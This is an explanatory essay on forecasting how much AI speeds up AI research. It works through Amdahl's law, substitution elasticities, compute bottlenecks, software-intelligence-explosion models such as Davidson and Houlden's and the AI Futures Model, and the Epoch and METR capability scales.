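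The new model helps laboratory A so little because its researchers spend only 11% of their time coding, and doubling their coding speed saves half of that. A different model that left coding at 8x but doubled the speed of everything else would raise laboratory A's overall speedup to 3.2x. A forecaster who saw only the model that doubled coding speed might conclude that AI's help had levelled off at laboratory A, and so fail to predict the jump when AI began to help with the other work.

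The gap narrows as σ rises. At σ = 1, laboratory A would report 2.83x, as would a laboratory with a 2.83x speedup on every task. Doubling AI's speedups would take laboratory A to 4x and the other to 5.66x. At σ = 2, both would start at 4.5x, and doubling would take them to 8.5x and 9x respectively, so a forecaster who ignored the task profile would make only a small error.

### When one number is accurate

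If AI speeds up every task by the same factor, the combined speedup equals that factor at any value of σ. Likewise, if a new model multiplies every task's speedup by 1.5, U also rises by a factor of 1.5, however uneven the earlier speedups were.

For small changes, a single number can also be a good approximation when the speedups are unequal. This follows from Hulten's theorem in economics. When resources are already well allocated, a small percentage improvement in one activity raises total output by that percentage times the activity's share of spending. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) has an example in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%. The loss is limited to 2% because workers can move to where they are now needed.

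In research, a task's share of time takes the place of its share of spending. If coding takes half the week and becomes 10% faster, researcher uplift is 4.8% at σ = 0, 4.9% at σ = 1 and 5% at σ = 2, differences too small to measure. At a coding uplift of 2x, the three results are 1.33x, 1.41x and 1.5x. At 8x, the highest result is two and a half times the lowest. The multipliers of 5, 25 or 250 used in some forecasts are therefore far too large for the way tasks combine to be ignored.

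To predict the effect of even a small speedup, a forecaster needs to know how researchers spend their time now, after earlier models have changed it. Another 10% increase in coding speed would speed up research by about 1% at laboratory A and almost 5% at laboratory B.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They begin with the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may then depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Coding at laboratory A shrinks in the same way as agriculture, from half the week to a ninth.

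Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call this the problem of weak links, meaning that σ between tasks is well below 1. In their accounts of past US growth, machines' productivity at a given task rose at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, and most of the benefit of automation came from shifting more tasks to these faster-improving machines. They still find that growth accelerates slowly even when machines do most tasks, because the remaining tasks limit it.

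Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of the weak links are gone. In an AI laboratory, the closest equivalent to choosing a hypothesis is choosing an experiment, so a forecaster who accepts Jones's argument should watch research taste more closely than coding.

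Weak links can also lie in the software that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training needs two processes and AI helps to improve only one. The total computing power is the sum of what each process uses, so Amdahl's law applies again. If each uses half the computing power and one becomes 8 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.78 times as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance, however much effort AI puts in.

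Critics of the weak-link argument reply that the list of necessary tasks isn't fixed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) identifies a fixed list as an assumption in Jones's work. When one kind of work becomes much easier, people look for methods that use more of it. A team that can produce code with little effort might build all five candidate designs instead of debating which is best, or write a program to check results that someone used to read by hand. Such changes amount to a higher σ in the formula. They take time, so σ is probably higher over several years than in the first months after a new tool arrives. But a team that tests five designs instead of one also needs more chips, so the shortage moves from code to chips.

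Another reply is that the weak links may not last. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks are poor substitutes, with σ between 0 and 1, but the share that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage with every 1% improvement in technology. In METR's simpler model, this share shrinks in the same way. That model's speedup, 1 ÷ (1 − f), is Amdahl's law when AI does a fraction f of the tasks instantly. At σ = 0.5, the speedup would be the square of that, or 400x instead of 20x when AI can do 95% of the tasks.

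The two sides therefore disagree at least as much about how quickly AI will take over the last human tasks as about σ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent a runaway acceleration if automation advances fast enough, but describes the evidence for this as indirect. Laboratory A doesn't help settle the disagreement, because its 2x ceiling holds only while AI does nothing for the other half of the work.

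### Experiment compute as a second input

Researcher uplift leaves out the chips that experiments need. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so abundant AI labour would not bring enormous speedups.

A shortage of chips can limit research more than a shortage of one kind of labour, because researchers who finish their code early can spend the time on other work but can't turn it into chips. Faster coding still raised output to 1.78x when σ = 0 between coding and other work. But if σ = 0 between labour and experiment compute, a laboratory that already has just enough people for its chips would gain nothing from more labour of any kind.

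Forecasters have made very different assumptions about how much experiment compute limits progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the cases in which it is the limit and concentrates on whether AI labour can replace human labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, so a 100x researcher uplift would leave progress unchanged in its model. It makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the equations simple.

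Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb lies in between. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates the speed of algorithmic progress as

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where both inputs are relative to their present levels. This is a Cobb-Douglas form, so σ is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling progress through labour alone takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Greenblatt would trust the rule for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and he leaves aside the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

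Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", as well as the reverse. Doubling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of 2.7x with a labour exponent of 0.7, and 10x with 0.3. He also attributes a third of overall AI progress to growth in training compute, which faster research doesn't affect. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to reach 2.5 times its old speed, which takes an uplift of about 5.3x under his central estimate.

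Anthropic appears to expect a much tighter bottleneck, estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift is the 4x that its staff reported for Mythos Preview, and a third of progress again comes from training compute, a doubling at 40x implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical that a true 40x would only double progress. But the staff and Greenblatt may not mean the same thing by productivity, and a survey that exaggerates uplift would make the bottleneck look tighter than it is.

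Company budgets offer another way to estimate the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of a third, doubling algorithmic progress would take an 8x uplift to labour. But the salary estimate includes the cost of final training runs, so labour's share of research spending alone could be higher. Budgets also reflect what companies believe about the value of people and chips, which may be wrong.

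Accounting for experiment compute reduces the gains at both laboratories. Under Greenblatt's central exponents, their shared researcher uplift of 1.78x gives each a progress multiplier of about 1.37. The new model raises this to 1.42 at laboratory A and 2.0 at laboratory B, so laboratory A still gains almost nothing from it.

A progress multiplier also leaves out the speedup from additional chips. Kwa calculates that if experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52x, research would go 5.1 times as fast. The additional chips would account for a factor of 2.55 and AI's help for the remaining factor of 2, which is the multiplier a company could truthfully report.

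### Whether labour can replace computing power

Greenblatt's rule puts no ceiling on the speedup, but there would be one if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute were below 1. The table applies the CES formula, using his exponents as the weights and holding the stock of chips fixed.

| σ between labour and compute | Progress with 2x labour | With 4x labour | With 30x labour |
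|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 2.1x | 6.5x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.4x | 12x |

The three versions give almost the same progress at an uplift of 2x, but at 30x the last gives nearly six times as much as the first. Even accurate observations of today's laboratories therefore do little to settle what would happen with a very large amount of AI labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' past behaviour. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using many more chips per employee. σ measures this response as the percentage by which chips per employee rise when wages rise by 1%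 relative to the price of chips.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. Their second version accounts for the growth of models. A test on a model close to the best available takes far more computing power than it did ten years ago, so they counted how many such tests a company could afford instead of how much computing power it had. The price of such a test rose faster than wages, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

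Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, the first estimate fell to 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements, whereas values above 1 imply substitutes.

The second estimate has a more basic weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on that ratio, so the assumption makes the number the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research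 compute on experiments in 2024, though different definitions of an experiment may explain part of the difference.

Averaging the two results would be a mistake because they answer different questions. Which question matters depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what happens at full size, the first result is closer to the truth, and better researchers can save a great deal of computing power. The second is closer if ideas often work in small models but fail in large ones.

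Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour and computing power probably substitute for each other more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have studied. In support, a commenter on the post noted that over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments changed by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of people doing frontier research changed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, this change in their ratio should have made one of them nearly worthless. A possible answer, in Whitfill and Wu's second version, is that experiments also grew larger, so the ratio of people to large experiments changed much less.

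In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total computing power as a current AI laboratory but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who agrees should also expect a laboratory with a vast number of fast AI researchers to make much more progress than today's. Otherwise, extra labour would have to stop helping at almost exactly the amount companies have now.

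The thought experiment is better evidence that faster researchers would help than that more researchers would. Companies choose how many people to hire, and would stop at about the point where another researcher adds little. But nobody chose how fast people think, so it would be a coincidence if they thought just fast enough to make full use of the chips.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better evidence. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. The table suggests a difficulty with the survey. Under Greenblatt's weights, the correct answer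 for twice the researchers is 1.38x if σ is 0.5 and 1.46x if σ is 1, and few managers could judge progress that finely. The correct answers would differ more for ten or thirty times the labour, but managers have no experience of such a company.

In METR's note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming. So a forecast that uses one exponent for labour up to very high speedups depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

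### More copies and faster copies

The labour term in Greenblatt's rule is serial uplift, so 30x means that everyone works 30 times as fast. Thirty times as many people at the old speed would help less, because some steps of research have to wait for earlier ones, the extra people have to coordinate, and some of them will try the same idea.

Economists often represent this loss with an exponent below 1 on the number of workers. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant said 0.4 was about the lowest value he had heard of, and thought it came from studies of software engineering. With that exponent, having 30 copies of every researcher is equivalent to making the original staff 3.9 times as fast. Greenblatt's rule then gives a progress multiplier of 2.1 for the copies, compared with 6.5 for making the original staff 30 times as fast. In their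 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed an even larger loss, counting 30 times as many workers as a factor of 3, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32.

AI researchers might lose less than this, since they may coordinate better than people do. But faster thinking helps less when experiments are long. If a training run takes a week, a researcher must wait a week before she can use its result to choose the next run, however fast she thinks. A laboratory in that position would gain more from shorter experiments than from even faster researchers.

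The share of work that AI does is another poor guide to speed. Redwood Research warns that AI can do 90% of the work and still be worth far less than the 10x speedup that Amdahl's law would give. One reason is that people spend time learning enough about a task to instruct the AI, and it is unclear how to count that time. If instructing and checking the AI takes up another 10% of the old working week, the speedup falls from 10x to 5x.

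## Forecasts with feedback and more than one skill

Combining the speedups on several tasks gives the pace of research at one moment. A forecast over several years must also include feedback, since better AI makes AI research faster. Such feedback is common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. A forecaster needs to know whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

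### One variable that feeds itself

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the moment when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on AI does all the research. The company gets no more chips, so only its software improves. Research improves the software, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour for further research.

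The pace then depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

If r = 2, doubling the cumulative input doubles software twice, so one doubling of software requires the cumulative input to grow only 1.41 times. Each software doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last. But software has also doubled, so twice as much AI labour is available, and the next doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last and 1.35 times as long. At r = 1, the added difficulty and the added labour cancel out, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

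The same condition follows from Davidson and Houlden's equations, written here without their constants:

S′ = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

L = S

S is the level of software, S′ the rate at which it rises, R research input, L labour and C experiment compute. The exponent β expresses how much harder software becomes to improve, λ the loss when many researchers work in parallel, and α the weight of labour relative to computing power. With C fixed, the growth rate S′ ÷ S is proportional to S^(λα − β). It rises as software improves if λα is greater than β, and r is λα ÷ β. Each doubling takes

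2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, where p = λα.

The figures of 0.71 and 1.35 assume p = 1, which means that parallel work causes no loss and that labour alone determines research input. Davidson and Houlden's central value for p is 0.3, because they set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, p = 1 | Same, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
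| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress about 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. With r = 2 and p = 1, software would become infinitely good 39 days after the start. To prevent this, they set a limit on how good software can get, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level, and lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They describe the distance to the limit as a massive uncertainty.

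In their central case, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away. After a sixth of that distance, r has fallen to 1 and progress begins to slow. By then the pace has risen only 10% to 15% above its starting level. Almost all the speed therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and r matters mostly because it determines how long the high speed lasts.

The eightfold jump is itself a single-number estimate. Four of the methods Davidson and Houlden considered gave 10x, 15x, 21x and 28x. They chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

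They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of progress to match three years of overall progress. At a steady 8x speedup, that takes nine months. Over the whole range of their inputs, they estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

### Where the value of r comes from

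Davidson and Houlden began with measured data and then made five adjustments:

- Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision gave 1.4, because training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
- Better training also makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, which they counted as doubling r to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raised it to 4.
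- A fixed supply of experiment compute lowered it to 3.
- Researchers could no longer find the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware, which lowered it to 1.7.
- They expected returns to worsen by the time AI could do all the research, and this brought r to 1.2.

The doubling in the second step is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. If the other adjustments keep the same proportions, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0, which is the threshold, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. The central forecast of acceleration therefore depends on how many extra workers a gain in ability is worth.

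Davidson and Houlden need this conversion because they use one number for everything AI can do. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. As a check, they estimated r from gains in running efficiency alone, which don't need the conversion, and got a value between 1 and 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to a benchmark model in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separately tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. The objection is persuasive for large gaps in ability. If an AI can't do a necessary task at all, a thousand copies can't do it either, so an r estimated by converting ability into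 copies will be misleading.

### Separating coding from research taste

In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the single stock of research labour with separate parts.

| Part of the model | What it affects | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding by people and AI | The number of experiments | Experiment compute |
| Experiment compute | The number of experiments | The company's supply of chips |
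| Research taste | The value of each experiment | How fast AI's taste improves |

Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by their value. It improves software, which raises effective compute. Effective compute then determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

The simulated future has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until the Automated Coder arrives. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher and people are no longer needed. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

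Additional coding labour helps less and less as the simulation proceeds, because a given stock of chips limits the number of experiments, however easy code becomes to write. The forecasters are very unsure how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, and their 90% range runs from 2x to about 200x.

This ceiling doesn't limit the gains from better taste, but those gains may start late. In the model, AI replaces only researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains. An AI with worse taste than the weakest researcher therefore doesn't change the average. As the AI improves, it replaces more people, and once it has replaced them all, every further gain in its taste raises the company's average by the same amount. A capability score could therefore rise steadily for years before the AI's taste began to speed up research.

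The forecasters also ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate after full automation, without more chips or further gains in coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. In the median case, doubling effective compute improves taste by 0.248 doublings, while the research needed for further progress rises by 0.315 doublings. Dividing 0.248 by 0.315 gives 0.79, which corresponds to r in Davidson and Houlden's formula with p = 1. At that value, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In the older *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

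The two groups' central estimates, 1.2 and 0.79, fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. Neither group is confident, and 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations have a taste-only singularity. Progress in the project's simulations can also accelerate without one, because they include growth in computing power, which Davidson and Houlden leave out. To estimate how fast taste improves, the project used how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on various other measures. If taste is unusually hard to train, this estimate is too high.

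The model separates help with coding from help with taste, but a single capability score, effective compute, determines both. Within a simulation, two AI systems with the same effective compute always have the same coding skill and the same taste. The model therefore can't represent a new training method that improves only coding. Across simulations, the forecasters vary how fast each skill improves, but they correlate the two rates, so fast progress in one tends to go with fast progress in the other.

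### Why the forecast moved

With median parameters, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. The closest equivalent among the *AI 2027* models gave January 2027, and a version in which time horizons grow exponentially gave September 2028, so the new date was between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay mainly to better modelling of how AI automates research, which changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence had. It divides the five-year difference as follows:

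| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI's help before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

The two-year item corrects two problems. In the old model, a permanent 2x speedup from AI made software efficiency grow twice as fast forever, even though software becomes harder to improve. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming this. The old model also overestimated AI's contribution in the years before the superhuman coder. About half of the overestimate came from a bug, and the rest came from optimistic interpolation between the present and that milestone.

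Neither correction required distinguishing coding from taste, so a forecaster could have made both in a model with a single speedup factor. METR's simpler model already includes diminishing returns. Only one year of the five-year shift, the year due to experiment compute, clearly comes from adding an input. The shift is therefore a stronger reason to check the feedback equations than to track more skills.

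Tracking taste mattered more for forecasting the years after coding is fully automated. The new model gives only a 38% chance that AI will go from superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as the old model's median, largely because the forecasters now expect taste to improve more slowly.

### Earlier models built from tasks

Forecasters had split research into tasks before. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI programmed the model behind it, known as the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers could change the model's parameters. Epoch AI later built a related model called GATE.

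As the AI Futures Project describes them, both models divide software and hardware research into many tasks. Forecasters use the human brain as a guide to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do all the tasks. They also estimate the gap between that amount and the amount needed to do 20% of them. The share of tasks AI can do and the computing power for running experiments and AI workers determine the total research input. More research improves software, and better software and more training compute let AI do more tasks.

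These models include many tasks but only one measure of capability, so they drop only one of the two simplifications. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and newer inputs move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median parameters give 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, neither model's creators claim it is a good guide to what happens after full automation.

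### Several kinds of research, one condition

AI can speed up research outside software too, for example in chip design. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research of every kind. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

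Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate the combined strength from a table of elasticities, with an entry for each pair of sectors. An invented example has two sectors, software for training models and software for running them efficiently. The second lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

| | Training software 1% better | Running software 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement in training software | +0.6% | +0.5% |
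| Rate of improvement in running software | +0.5% | +0.6% |

For software to keep growing by the same percentage, each 1% gain has to raise its rate of improvement by 1%. Neither kind can do this alone, since a 1% gain raises its own rate by only 0.6%. But a 1% gain in one kind also raises the other's rate by 0.5%, so if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster and percentage growth accelerates. If that cross-effect were 0.3% instead, the total would be 0.9% and percentage growth would slow.

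A similar calculation works when the entries are less symmetrical. For some mix of percentage gains, the table gives rates of improvement in the same proportions, multiplied by a single number. The largest such number is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. In the example it is 1.1.

So as long as the elasticities stay constant, one number can show whether a network of sectors will accelerate, even if the sectors differ. But a forecaster can calculate that number only after estimating every entry in the table, and can't infer it from how much AI speeds up research today.

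Two networks with the same eigenvalue can also develop very differently. Suppose that a 1% gain in training software raises its own rate of improvement by 1.1%, a 1% gain in running software raises its own rate by 0.5%, and neither helps the other. The eigenvalue is again 1.1, but only training software accelerates, while growth in running software slows down. Forecasting how many AI researchers the company could run would require the whole table.

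The elasticities can also change, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the condition holds only for their current values. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more AI labour currently does little for training research. If its effect fell to zero, the link from running software to training software would disappear.

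In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the equations became infinite. The simulation assumes that AI already does all the software research, so the six years don't run from today.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback in 2026, when people still did much of the research. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

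returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch's index and estimate from past models that making software 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. The feedback then sustains itself if each additional point on the index increases research effort by at least 15%.

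Suppose a company raises its research effort by 1%. Eventually, its software becomes 1% more efficient and its models gain 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, the gain adds another 1%, and the cycle repeats without weakening. If each point adds less than that, each round is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown any speedup, and Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own, but is getting stronger. At 9%, an initial 1% increase in research effort still grows to about 2.3% after all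 the later rounds, so AI can speed up research substantially even while the feedback is below the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of the research input. If labour's weight is a third, as in the salary estimate they cite, even a true 4x gain for researchers multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

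The threshold could also be lower. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for growth in algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold roughly doubles the returns to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again.

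An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. In the staff surveys that Kokotajlo extrapolated, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x within seven months. If eight of the 16 points came in that period, each was worth nearly 15%, almost exactly the threshold. This calculation is only suggestive because the surveys aren't strictly comparable, but it shows why an estimate below the threshold is weak evidence about the following year. Whitfill and Cunningham call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

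The calculation also uses a general capability index to measure AI's ability to improve algorithms. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI might keep getting better at optimising its own training, where results are easy to check, while making ordinary progress at messier work. A forecaster might see little sign of this in the general index alone, or might expect too much from AI elsewhere by looking only at the pace of algorithmic research.

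### What more parameters cost

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, METR's simpler model has 8, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation has 4. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Every new channel adds more parameters. Cunningham and colleagues need five more elasticities to include the effect of economic growth on research, and they have little direct evidence for how much capability raises economic output.

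It can also be hard to tell whether a result comes from the added detail or from the new inputs. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI's help builds up gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rose from 17% to 32%. But they had also raised the central r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limit on software further away. They think those changes probably explain the increase.

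A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily rest on fewer guesses. Davidson and Houlden's r is one parameter, but it includes five adjustments, and readers can dispute these only because they published each step. The *AI 2027* forecasters made an even less visible assumption by leaving out diminishing returns. No parameter represented it, so nobody had to choose a value, and the forecasters overlooked it.

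Separate parameters are most useful when someone can measure the parts and they change at different rates. Companies know how many chips they have, so a forecaster can check experiment compute, but research taste is harder to measure. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, AI would have the taste of a median researcher at about the time it made coding ten times faster, and he thought this sounded about right. If taste follows coding that closely, tracking it separately changes the forecast very little, but if it lags by several years, a company could have an Automated Coder and still wait a long time for the rest of research to speed up.

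The forecasters also adjust their detailed model's results. Lifland set his median date about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He also raised from 43% to 60% the chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model the period after coding is automated currently matter more than evidence about the parameters.

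## Putting AI capability on a single scale

Most of the forecasts described so far calculate how much AI speeds up research from a single score for AI's ability. No single test can supply that score for long, because benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare AI models, often go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Once two models both score close to 100%, the benchmark can't show which is better. Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale that covers a much longer stretch of progress, Epoch by combining many benchmarks and METR by using tasks of very different lengths.

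### How Epoch fits its index

The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that slopes differ because some benchmarks have a wider range of question difficulty than others. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models near that level very well and other models hardly at all, so its slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope.

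Nobody sets these values by hand, since the scores themselves determine them. An invented example has two models and two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 95% | 88% |

Running the curve backwards, with ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), turns model A's scores into 1 and −2, and model B's into 3 and 2. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the forecaster has to choose them. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Doing the same with benchmark 1 makes model A's capability 1 and model B's 3. For benchmark 2, that leaves two equations:

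slope × (1 − difficulty) = −2

slope × (3 − difficulty) = 2

Subtracting the first from the second gives a slope of 2, and the difficulty is then also 2.

Suppose a third model has taken only benchmark 2 and scored 50%. Its capability must be 2, so it should score about 88% on benchmark 1. The index can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests.

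In the example, four scores exactly determine four unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 253 unknowns and 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No set of values reproduces every score, so they chose the values that minimized the total squared error plus a small penalty on large values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

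Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. One of the original units equals about 24 points on this scale. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Because Epoch fits all the results together, new results can change the scores of old models. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier edition and 153.06 in September 2026.

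### Time horizon as a similar fit

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it has estimated how long skilled people take. For each model it then fits a similar curve:

chance of success = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

A task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length, and a model's capability is the logarithm of its time horizon. If the horizon is two hours and the slope is 1 for each doubling of length, the model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is only about 46 minutes.

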